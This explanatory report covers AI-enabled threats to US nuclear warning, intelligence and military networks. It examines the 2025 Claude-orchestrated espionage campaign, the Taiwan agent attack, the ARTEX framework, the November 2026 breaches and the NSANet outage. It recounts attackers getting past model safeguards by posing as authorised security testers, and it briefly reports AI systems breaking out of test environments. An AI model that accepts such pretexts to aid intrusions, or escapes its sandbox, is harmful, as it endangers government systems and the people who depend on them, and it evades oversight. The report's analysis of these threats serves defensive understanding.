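# AI disruption of government surveillance and military communications: cases, escalation and policy

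## What do intelligence and military agencies depend on that an AI could disrupt?

Governments watch other states through satellites, radars and signals intelligence, which means intercepting communications and other electronic signals. They direct their armed forces over networks that carry sensor data to commanders and political leaders and carry orders back. Nearly all of these systems run on software, and spies and criminals have used software flaws to break into government networks for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now find and exploit such flaws, sometimes with little human help, and agencies are installing AI on their own networks. A state or criminal gang may use AI to attack a government network, an AI may do damage that nobody ordered, or AI may cause a failure indirectly, for instance by finding so many flaws that agencies have to repair too many systems at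 once.

Most of the systems at risk are secret, but the one that would warn an American president of a nuclear attack is partly public. The Pentagon publishes an outline of it, Congress audits it, and historians have the records of its worst false alarms.

### From a missile launch to an order

Early warning systems are the satellites, radars and processing centres that detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. A missile launched at the United States from a silo on another continent would arrive in less than half an hour.

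Military agencies depend first on sensors to collect information. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that infrared satellites detect a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars at sites from California to Greenland then track it through the middle of its flight. Without the satellites, the first warning would come from radar, later in a short flight, while losing the radars would leave a heat detection with no track. American practice calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, officially termed "dual phenomenology" in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) says the system raises an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat.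 The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* is less strict, describing the second source as an aid to a credible assessment. On either account, losing one kind of sensor also removes the means of checking the other.

Agencies also depend on the links that carry sensor reports, which include land lines, undersea cables, radio and satellites, some of them commercial. If an attacker cuts these links, the sensors keep working but nobody receives their reports. At first, it is hard for people at the receiving end to tell whether the link or the sensor has failed.

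Then computers have to match the flash detected by the satellite to the radar's track, work out the missile's trajectory, and estimate where and when it will land. This happens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. One NORAD tool, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 sensors that used to be in separate systems, according to Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. If the processing fails, operators still have raw feeds and telephones, but they don't have time to compare hundreds of feeds by hand.

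Humans do the analysis. Officers hold voice conferences with the crews at the sensor sites to check that the displays are right, and look for intelligence that supports or contradicts them. NORAD's commander then judges whether an attack on North America is under way. An attacker could disrupt this analysis without touching the warning computers by keeping the officers from reaching the crews, which would leave them with automated output that no crew had confirmed.

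The assessment then goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in an emergency conference. If this link fails, even a correct assessment reaches nobody with the authority to act on it. The last link carries orders from the President through command centres to the missile silos, bombers and submarines. If it fails, the forces cannot receive instructions, including any order to stop.

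Ordinary intelligence moves more slowly along much the same links, from an intercepted call to a database, an analyst and a morning briefing. Losing a few hours may do little harm in a quiet week but could matter a great deal in a crisis. GovCIO Media's *Intelligence CIOs Warn AI Agents Could Accelerate Cyberattacks* reports that Roger Greenwell, chief information officer of the agency that runs the Pentagon's networks, told a conference in August 2026, "We can't afford the downtime."

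### Nuclear command, control and communications

The missile warning passed through part of the Pentagon's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems through which leaders receive warning and direct nuclear forces. The Pentagon gives NC3 five functions. Situation monitoring gathers and assesses information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning prepares options for using nuclear weapons, and decision-making covers the review and consultation when leaders consider using them. Force direction carries out the decision to launch, halt or disable weapons. Force management keeps crews trained and equipment in repair.

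Nobody outside government seems to have a firm count of the systems that make up US nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, while Saltini and colleagues say "more than 200". Lt. Gen. John Shanahan notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns over 100. Even the estimate of 250 understates the possible targets, because a "staggering" number of other networks and sensors, as Shanahan puts it, feed into the nuclear enterprise without belonging to it. Most NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement.

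The nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system must always let the President's order through and must never let a weapon go off without one. Much of its hardware is old, and some of its safety may have come from its age. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, points out that the shift from analog to digital equipment brings speed and resilience but also weaknesses that the old equipment did not have. Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would hold up under cyberattack.

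How much AI NC3 already uses depends on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner describe rule-based programs that detect missile launches in sensor data and pass them to human operators for validation. Shanahan wrote in the same month that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. They can both be right if Shanahan means newer systems that learn from data. But Mishra and Reiner list Pathfinder under machine learning, which makes that reading less plausible. Shanahan worries more about AI outside the formal nuclear system, in tools that sort images or draft assessments, because it may shape what leaders believe without their knowing AI was involved.

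### How the networks keep outsiders out

American agencies keep separate networks for different levels of secrecy. The military's unclassified network connects to the public internet through guarded gateways. Secret material travels on another network, and top secret intelligence on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS). The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, has its own classified network, NSANet. Attack of the Fanboy's *NSA internal network used to share classified information faces an outage* reports that a former senior official described NSANet as "more of a network of networks" with many redundancies, so there is probably no single machine that somebody could switch off to disable it.

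An air-gapped network has no connection to the public internet, so a hacker abroad cannot reach it directly. But people still have to bring software updates, documents and new equipment across the gap, and any of these can carry malicious code. In October 2008, a five-person team looking into suspicious activity on a Defense Department network found 1,500 pieces of Russian malicious software. Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) says this breach of a classified network led to the creation of U.S. Cyber Command. An air gap makes it harder for intruders to get in, send instructions or take data out, but air gaps have failed before against people working without modern AI.

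The air gap is also less physical than the name suggests. Classified traffic often shares cables and satellite links with less secret traffic, and encryption keeps the two apart. Encryption protects the content, but if someone breaks a shared cable or router, the classified traffic stops too.

Compartments limit the damage inside a network. A user with a valid login sees only the material their job requires, so a stolen account should expose only that material. Sharing between agencies increases the potential damage. Agencies widened their connections so that analysts could see each other's work, and roughly 600 organisations connect to JWICS, according to Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency. GovCIO Media quotes him on the danger that one automated system's actions could have cascading effects across the connected networks.

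Backup channels are the last protection. If the command centre in the Pentagon goes down, Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska can take over, and if both are lost, aircraft can. One modified Boeing 747 is always ready to take off within minutes as a flying command post, and another type of aircraft can relay orders to submarines and even launch land-based missiles. IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* (2026) reports that while NSANet was down in November 2026, officials told CNN that other secure networks could still carry urgent intelligence to the President. But backups help against a failure only if they do not share its cause. This matters for AI in particular, because two channels that run the same flawed program may fall to the same attack. Switching to a backup also gets messages moving again without showing whether their contents can be trusted.

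### Stolen, false and missing information

Security engineers classify the damage by what it does to information. In a breach of confidentiality, someone steals it. The NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) lists an October 2026 warning, issued with the FBI, that hackers linked to the Chinese government were combining automated and hands-on tools to steal sensitive data, though automated tools need not involve AI. Every part of the warning chain still works after a theft, so an agency may not notice it for years, while its adversary learns what the sensors can detect and how to avoid them.

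A loss of availability means that the service stops. NSANet's outage is an example, whatever caused it. The Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026) reports that the outage disrupted operations, though the agency said its mission-critical capabilities kept running.

A breach of integrity means that information is wrong but looks right. The best example is an accident on 9 November 1979, when test data got into NORAD's live missile warning system and appeared as a Soviet attack. Ten interceptor aircraft took off from three bases and missile bases went on low-level alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officials stood down after six minutes because satellite data had not confirmed an attack. The Pentagon's investigator could never reproduce the failure. The following June, a faulty computer chip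 caused a similar failure, and on 3 June 1980 the main warning centres all received notice of a large incoming strike, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*. A call about one of these alarms woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night. Sources disagree on the date. The Union of Concerned Scientists says June 1980, while the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says November 1979 and reports that Brzezinski was about to telephone the President.

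These episodes show why false data can be worse than no data. When a screen goes blank, operators know that something is wrong and have a procedure to follow: call the site, switch to the backup and treat the data as missing. A false report gives them no such warning. People down the chain trust it because they trust the system that produced it, so they can do their jobs properly and still act on bad information. The backup carries the same false report. Once operators discover the error, they can no longer be sure which earlier reports were true. False data can also hide an attack. A screen that shows an empty sky during an attack does more harm than a blank one, because a blank screen would at least have prompted someone to call the site.

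Silence can do harm, and it would be disastrous for a president facing a real missile attack, but people can notice it and plan for it.

After the false alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown conceded in a secret memo to Carter that the automated parts of the system "may generate ambiguous or misleading indications". According to Time's summary of the memo when it became public, Brown saw no chance that anyone would take an irretrievable step based on ambiguous computer information. The record supports him, but it covers only accidents. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, judged that NORAD's changes, including error checks on outgoing messages, should prevent a repeat of those particular failures. An intelligent attacker, unlike a worn-out chip, would try to make a second source, such as the satellites, confirm the false warning. Heat sensors and radars are hard to fool together, but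 an attacker could instead target the computers that combine their data. Brown's assurance is therefore only as reliable as the independent check people have on the warnings.

### AI agents and the four cases

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It makes decisions and acts "with minimal human intervention", according to CSIAC's *Agentic AI Strategic Adoption in the DoD* (2025), written for the Defense Department. Conventional malicious code follows the instructions its programmer wrote, while an agent can try one route, read the error message and try another. An agent can also already be inside an agency's network. Agencies are deploying agents on their own networks with legitimate access, and the intelligence community's chief information officer, Doug Cossa, has suggested that each may need a kind of digital birth certificate, according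 to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026).

AI could stand behind a disruption in four ways, which differ in who, if anyone, meant it to happen.

A state may direct the AI. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an exercise in which an AI agent played the attacker in a crisis over Taiwan. The agent targeted training data, suppliers' connections, access permissions and human approval processes. The exercise suggested a campaign that would combine long-term access, selective disruption and altered data to slow American mobilisation while leaving its origin in doubt. Such a campaign would involve all three kinds of harm. Because the exercise was a game, it shows what planners find plausible but doesn't establish what an agent could do to a real network.

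Criminals and other private attackers may also use AI, for money or for a cause. An attack is AI-enabled when people choose the target and an AI carries out much of the work, whether those people work for a ministry or a gang. A gang has less patience and money than an intelligence service, and probably less control over its tools. In Axios' *How to protect against a major AI-enabled cyberattack*, former officials and security experts described several dangers, including cybercriminals losing control of their AI agents.

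An incident of that sort would come close to the case of an AI acting without orders, in which an agent doing some other task, perhaps a harmless one, breaks into or damages a system that nobody chose as a target. In August 2026, Mathew cited incidents at three AI companies in which AI systems taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed test environments to gather more information. Such an act does not necessarily mean that anyone has permanently lost control, since the operators may notice and shut the system down within the hour.

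In the remaining case, AI disrupts a network indirectly. AI tools find flaws in widely used software, agencies rush to install patches, and an old system fails to restart afterward. Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave this account of the November 2026 outages in a statement quoted in Republic World's *NSA Internal Network Goes Offline Amid Week Of US System Outages*. He said AI exposes flaws so fast that it puts "tremendous strain on systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change". People who depend on a network can lose service this way without an attack. Cossa had told the August conference to expect the surge of patches to last at least two years.

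## Which attacks on government agencies have been carried out with AI?

Most publicly known AI-enabled attacks on government agencies look like spying, and the evidence for them varies in strength. In one case it comes from a company's records of its own AI model's activity, while in others it comes from anonymous officials.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, noticed that somebody was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.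 Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and said government agencies were among the victims.

A person started each operation by entering a target. The attackers' software then split the job into small tasks, such as looking for exposed services or testing a login, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked harmless by itself. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, but the attackers told it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This deception worked long enough for them to launch the campaign.

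Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The humans decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At those rates, one person could in principle run about two dozen such jobs at once.

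The percentage is less certain than it looks. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and any such figure depends on what is counted. For example, choosing which ministry to attack takes only a few minutes, so it is a tiny share of the effort even though it determines the purpose of the whole operation.

Claude also made things up, reporting logins that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though its finding was about a 2025 model. The attackers relied mostly on free programs that security testers use every day. When Anthropic compared the campaign with other misuse in 2026, it found that the group had used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. The campaign stood out because an AI agent coordinated the techniques.

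Almost everything known about this case comes from Anthropic, which named no victims and did not explain how it traced the group to China. The company's logs are good evidence of what Claude did but weaker evidence of who gave the instructions and what happened to the stolen data, because Anthropic could see only the part of the operation that ran through Claude.

### Taiwan, July 2026

In the next well-documented case, attackers hit Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves between 1 and 4 July 2026, according to ExecutiveBiz (2026). The Israeli security firm Dream found the attackers' working files in an online archive and published its analysis on 12 August.

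The attackers built their system from two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, and ran up to eight agents at once, each with its own target or technique. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, some of which belonged to the justice ministry. The agents also scanned for weaknesses in a nuclear safety agency, a government email system, the government's IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies.

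The system could change its approach partway through the attack. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*, the AI searched vulnerability databases and security publications during dedicated research phases for techniques that suited its target. The attackers got past the models' safeguards by describing the job as an authorised security test, as the 2025 attackers had.

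Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", which SecureWorld's headline changed to "fully autonomous". But Dream stressed how much work people had done beforehand to adjust the system to the task, tune how the agents coordinated and refine how they chose between options. People seem to have done more of their work before the attack than during it.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed part of the story on 13 August, after the Financial Times reported Dream's findings. The ministry blamed overseas hackers who combined manual hacking with help from AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). This description allows for more human involvement than Dream's phrase does. The ministry added that the affected agencies had dealt with the incident. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven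 hacking campaign in July* notes that the ministry did not mention China. Many experts suspect a Chinese operator, but neither Taiwan nor Dream has confirmed one. The figures for accounts and records come from Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters.

Taiwan's cybersecurity institute began sending warnings on 20 July. If Dream's dates are right, that was more than two weeks after the last wave, so the defenders were slow either to notice the attack or to warn others.

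### ARTEX and the FBI's warning

The attackers in the 2025 and Taiwan cases had to build their own systems for coordinating AI agents. Attackers have been able to download one since July 2026, when a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. ARTEX automates penetration testing, in which an organisation lets testers break into its network to find weak points before criminals do. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps, from surveying the target to copying its data.

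ARTEX contains no AI model of its own and works with models from many companies. Analysis of attackers' copies showed that most used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, which had no observable safeguards against requests presented as penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) takes this from an alert that the FBI issued on 13 November. The choice of model matters for defence because Anthropic could ban the 2025 attackers' accounts, but no company can cut off an attacker who runs an open model on private computers.

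The FBI warned that various hackers had used ARTEX AI agents since at least August against organisations in government, defence, telecommunications, finance and other sectors. Some gained administrator access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the FBI as saying that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run several complex operations at once. The FBI also found it especially good at breaking into poorly monitored systems, such as supplier portals and old services.

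The alert cited thefts of personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, and an attack on ConnectWise, which provides IT services to other firms. Accounts of the ConnectWise attack differ on its scale. The FBI wrote that the breach gave access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but Microsoft, which investigated it, wrote that the attackers tried to sign in to that many, as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) points out. The security firm Huntress identified at least 162 that the attackers had got into, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026).

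Most ARTEX attempts seem to fail. Microsoft found that most of the targeting by Storm-0940, its name for the group behind the ConnectWise attack, did not succeed. The security firm CrowdStrike counted more than 200 organisations that a Chinese espionage group had targeted with ARTEX, and iAfrica reports at least nine confirmed victims, or about one in twenty. The Vanguard USA reports a much higher figure from CrowdStrike, about 140 targets breached in 11 days. Even the lower rate could be worthwhile for an attacker, since each extra attempt costs so little.

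Failed attacks are also easy to notice. *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (Singh, 2026) reports that Storm-0940 made more than 151,000 failed attempts to log in to 327 accounts at eight organisations over five days in October. By default, ARTEX does not try to hide such bursts of activity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre observed that tools of this kind "trade stealth for speed" and warned that later ones may not, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Defenders who keep good logs can therefore see an ARTEX attack coming, but may have only minutes to respond. In one case Microsoft described, an agent went from searching public code for a secret key to taking data from the victim's cloud storage in five minutes.

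Autumn-27 took down the original ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse and denied any part in the attacks. Copies kept circulating, a commercial version went on sale, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Microsoft has named Chinese and North Korean state groups among the users. South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks, mostly using ARTEX, on more than 90 organisations. The European Commission shut down two staff applications, for personnel matters and medical expenses, after an ARTEX attack, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*.

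### The American breaches of November 2026

In the second half of November, reports of intrusions at several American agencies came out within days of each other. They followed a run of technology failures, including the NSANet outage, that officials said were not cyberattacks. The government has confirmed some of the breaches, which were separate from those failures.

The first reported breach was at the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use to share warrants and information about suspects. FBI Director Kash Patel confirmed that the bureau was investigating a hack of the database but gave no details. President Trump also appeared to confirm the breach, telling Fox News on 21 November, "it's not good. I don't like that." *String of US Federal Breaches Widens*, a round-up of the incidents, reports that the FBI had a separate breach in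 September, which the hacking group ShinyHunters claimed.

In the same week, an outage at the Department of Agriculture affected services it uses to pay farmers. Sources told NBC News that a cyberattack had caused the outage, according to Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked*.

On 24 November, The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a system used by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. Analysts use the system to study open-source intelligence, meaning information anyone can find or buy. The breach also affected the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps. The Times's sources were anonymous, and some of them believed the hackers had used ARTEX. The trade publication Nextgov also reported a link to ARTEX.

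The CIA declined to comment and the NGA did not respond. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that an ODNI official told CNN there had been "no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems". That comes close to confirming the breach, but the official did not say what the intruders did. TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data* states that they stole data. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) more cautiously reports that nobody has established what, if anything, they stole.

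The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) disclosed more. It collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions, which the government uses to watch for money laundering and terrorist finance. FinCEN announced that an intruder had accessed a limited subset of its systems and that it had taken some systems offline as a precaution. The website banks use to file most reports kept working, though FinCEN extended some deadlines. It did not disclose how the intruder got in or whether they took any data.

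The remaining two cases involve the armed forces. The Associated Press and Reuters reported that hackers had entered Cloud One, an Air Force cloud computing platform. A source described the breach as minor and said it did not affect classified or mission-critical systems. Nextgov reported that somebody had used ARTEX against the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command. One source said the attack had little effect.

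| System | Who has confirmed a breach | Reported link to ARTEX | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source analysis system (CIA, ODNI, NGA) | Unnamed sources; an unnamed ODNI official commented on the effects | Yes, from unnamed sources | Exposure of unclassified information |
| National Crime Information Center (FBI) | FBI Director Patel confirmed an investigation into a hack | Yes, from unnamed officials | Not public |
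| Department of Agriculture systems | Unnamed sources | Yes, from unnamed officials | Outage in services that pay farmers |
| FinCEN | FinCEN | None | Some systems offline as a precaution |
| Cloud One (Air Force) | Unnamed sources | None | Minor, according to a source |
| Cyber Defense Command (Pentagon) | Unnamed sources | Yes, from unnamed sources | Minor, according to a source |

No official has publicly tied ARTEX to any breach in the table. The FBI's alert of 13 November did not mention these incidents. The closest to an official link is a 30 November announcement by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the government's civilian networks. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns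 of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* notes that CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the agencies. The American government has therefore confirmed that hackers used AI agents against federal agencies, but the names of those agencies are known only from leaks.

### What a spy could learn from an unclassified system

The open-source system held nothing formally secret, and TechRadar describes its contents as information available to anyone. A foreign intelligence service can read the news for itself, so it would care more about which parts of the news American analysts were reading.

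Anyone who can see what American analysts search for can learn what has caught their attention and what they have overlooked. For example, if analysts who normally ignore a certain naval base spend a week searching for ship movements and satellite pictures of it, an attacker who sees those searches can start looking for the leak or change the plan. If the same analysts show no interest in a second base where preparations are under way, the attacker learns that too, which may be more useful. Ben Bernstein of Huntress made this point to Nextgov, warning that such access could reveal blind spots without breaking into a classified network. Aleksandr Yampolskiy, who runs the security firm SecurityScorecard, similarly warned that it could expose gaps in what the agencies collect.

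Some of the material may itself be sensitive. Spy agencies buy commercial data, which can be highly revealing when someone combines several datasets, according to Tehran Times' *CIA and two other spy agencies hacked, unclassified data exposed*, which reprints New York Times reporting.

The agencies also can't do open-source research on air-gapped systems, because analysts who study foreign websites need internet access, which gives outsiders some chance of reaching the systems they use. The damage from this breach depends on whether the system kept a record of analysts' searches and whether the hackers copied it, and officials have disclosed neither.

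### The attribution to China

When the spy agencies' breach became public in November, investigators did not know who was behind it. Two people familiar with the case told The New York Times that early signs, including the use of ARTEX, suggested China. On 4 December, American officials told the newspaper that hackers linked to China were probably behind the breaches of systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* and Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex*, which both relay the newspaper's account, do not mention FinCEN or Cloud One.

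Neither outlet reports any evidence beyond the officials' word and the use of ARTEX. The tool by itself is weak evidence of where the attackers come from. A Chinese engineer wrote it, but he published it for anyone to download, and by November its users included North Korean spies and a South Korean criminal gang.

The attribution is still plausible. Chinese intelligence services have been breaking into American government networks for 15 years, and Microsoft had already identified several China-based groups that use ARTEX. One of them, Storm-0940, had been targeting government and defence organisations weeks earlier. But as Gulf News notes, Microsoft's findings do not establish that the same group attacked the American agencies. The officials may also have secret evidence, as governments often do in such cases, but outsiders cannot assess it until the officials publish some of it.

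It is also unclear whether this was one campaign. Specialists told The New York Times that so many simultaneous intrusions were unusual, but two of CNN's sources thought the breach at the spy agencies was unrelated to the one at the FBI. Both could be right, since several groups in one country can start using the same free tool in the same month. Republic World reports that it was still uncertain whether the activity differed from the opportunistic probing of earlier Chinese campaigns.

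China denied the charge. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, said that Beijing opposed "politically motivated disinformation" and the use of cybersecurity to smear China. The embassy had answered Microsoft's October accusation in nearly the same terms, adding that China fights hacking under its own laws. Because China routinely denies such accusations, its denial is little evidence of whether this one is true. Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and neither disputed the charge nor treated it as an emergency.

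### Automation under human direction

Some security specialists think the word "autonomous" overstates what these systems do on their own. "There's still a human in there somewhere," Cris Thomas of the code security company Semgrep told Reuters about the Taiwan attack. Somebody capable had to choose the victim, set an objective and give the order. Researchers had objected similarly to Anthropic's account of the 2025 campaign, pointing out how much work the human operators still had to do.

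Others dispute that AI has brought new kinds of attack. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security firm Black Duck accepted that the agents in Taiwan ran the intrusion from end to end, but said they "invented nothing new to run it with", according to TechRadar. The agents exploited familiar mistakes in how systems check identities and expose services. Microsoft and CISA have both said that ARTEX also relies on known techniques and flaws.

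The sceptics are right about the facts. In the two campaigns with detailed records, people chose the targets and built the system. No public estimate exists of the AI's share of the work in the American breaches, and the presence of ARTEX does not show how much of the work an operator left to it. These were AI-enabled attacks, and nothing in the record suggests that an AI chose an agency and attacked it on its own initiative.

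This is not very reassuring, though. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and spent their time on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents reduce the skilled labor needed to examine a system closely, so an attacker can now comb through a forgotten website or an old supplier portal that no skilled person would have bothered with. An agency with thousands of such systems was relying, knowingly or not, on attackers ignoring them.

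Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Roth, who notes that an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take an important system offline can still take an hour. That delay was tolerable when intruders needed days to find their way around. It is a large part of the time available when they can gain administrator privileges in under three hours, and far too long when the theft takes five minutes.

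### Espionage and disruption

Nearly all the known damage comes from intruders seeing or stealing confidential information. The 2025 group looked for data of intelligence value, and the attackers in Taiwan took passwords and personnel files. In the American cases, the main worry is what the intruders saw. None of the reports describes hackers altering what an agency's analysts or commanders see on their screens, or stopping a warning system, a spy agency's sensors or a military command link.

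When services stopped, the defenders had often shut them down themselves. FinCEN took its own systems offline, the European Commission shut down its staff applications, and ConnectWise temporarily closed its backup service. Such shutdowns are disruptive, and an attacker might use a conspicuous intrusion to push an agency into switching off something it needs, but they differ from an attack that disables a network directly. The outage at the Department of Agriculture is the most likely example of an AI-enabled attack that interrupted a government service, but it is unclear whether the hackers broke something or the department shut the service down.

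Spying and sabotage require the same access to a network. In December 2025 American and Canadian agencies warned that hackers linked to China were using malicious software to stay inside government networks for long periods, partly for "potential sabotage". AsiaOne's *Chinese-linked hackers use back door for potential 'sabotage,' US and Canada say* (2025) reports that the hackers were inside one victim's network for well over a year. The warning did not involve AI. In Taiwan, the agents' targeting of a nuclear safety agency and energy companies might have been preparation for something worse than theft, or the system might simply have been scanning everything it could reach. Taiwan's National Security Bureau says China timed some of its conventional hacking in 2025 to coincide with military drills.

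By November 2026, Microsoft had seen Salt Typhoon, a group it places in China, add ARTEX to its tools. The group had earlier broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies, as the White House confirmed in December 2024. It intercepted the calls and texts of people in government and politics, and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. There is no public report of AI being used in those breaches.

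The public record probably overrepresents noisy attacks, because defenders notice them. An operator who wanted to stay inside a military network until a crisis would have good reason to avoid a tool that makes thousands of failed logins a minute, or to use it only where getting caught did not matter. A slow, quiet attack on a classified system using AI would be much less likely to have become public.

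## Did AI cause the NSA network outage of November 2026?

NSANet, the NSA's classified internal network, failed on 17 November 2026, a week before the breach at the spy agencies became public. Officials say nobody attacked it. They say AI tools helped researchers find serious flaws in a common programming language, and some NSA systems failed to restart after the agency installed the fixes. This account is probably right, though the evidence comes mostly from one official and unnamed people. If it is right, AI contributed to the outage only indirectly, by helping researchers find the flaws.

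### From 17 to 20 November

The trouble began early on a Tuesday, but NSANet never went down completely. *NSA Net, agency's classified internal network, faces unspecified disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) cites a person familiar with the problem who said the network was still working intermittently. Tens of thousands of people normally sign in each morning, so the NSA asked staff at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, to arrive in shifts to reduce the load. That evening it told them to come to work as usual, but hours later it closed the campus to everyone but essential staff, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*. Nobody has explained the reversal.

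Reports of the recovery conflict, partly because a network can be running before everyone can use it. On Wednesday two people told CBS News that NSANet was back up. The same day Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, quoted a source who agreed it was working but said that logging in strained it most, so managers were still letting people in gradually. The source guessed that full service was another day or two away. On Thursday most headquarters staff were still at home, and Fox News' sources described the network as at least partially down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Something Is Very Wrong At The NSA* (2026).

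The latest accounts date the recovery to Friday, 20 November. Cedar News' *NSA internal network outage resolved after 3 days, sources say* (2026), which reprints CNN, reports that the NSA told employees to return at staggered times. A recorded message said headquarters was operating normally "with exceptions", and Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports that some buildings were still opening late. Most reports say the disruption lasted three days. A Turkish summary of CNN's reporting, *ABD basını NSA'nın gizli ağı NSANet'teki kesintinin giderildiğini öne sürdü*, says it lasted about four and adds that some employees had come in several times when called but had gone home without managing to log in.

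The outage also reached an NSA centre in Georgia that handles signals intelligence and cyber operations for the Middle East, where the United States was at war with Iran. CNN's *NSA outage hits key facility for Middle East intel operations* reports that staff there could not use NSANet to reach colleagues in the region and switched to backup systems. Two people told Matishak that the outage did not harm the centre's intelligence operations. Both accounts can be true, since CNN describes NSANet as essentially a giant classified email system. An American official in a Middle Eastern capital might lose access to a report for a while and then get it by another route. Nobody has disclosed how long any such delays lasted.

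The NSA kept intercepting foreign communications, according to NBC's sources. President Trump was in Asia to meet the leaders of China and Russia, and Matishak's sources said the outage did not limit the agency's support for the trip. One of CNN's sources said many of the NSA's other networks were unaffected because they were so old and isolated from one another. The outage mainly disrupted everyday desk work. Officials at other agencies noticed that their NSA contacts were offline for all of Tuesday.

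### The official explanation

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, explained the outage on television on the first day. His explanation starts with PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers and is used by about 70 percent of websites. Organisations can also use it for internal pages and databases, so a flaw in PHP can affect even a network with no internet connection.

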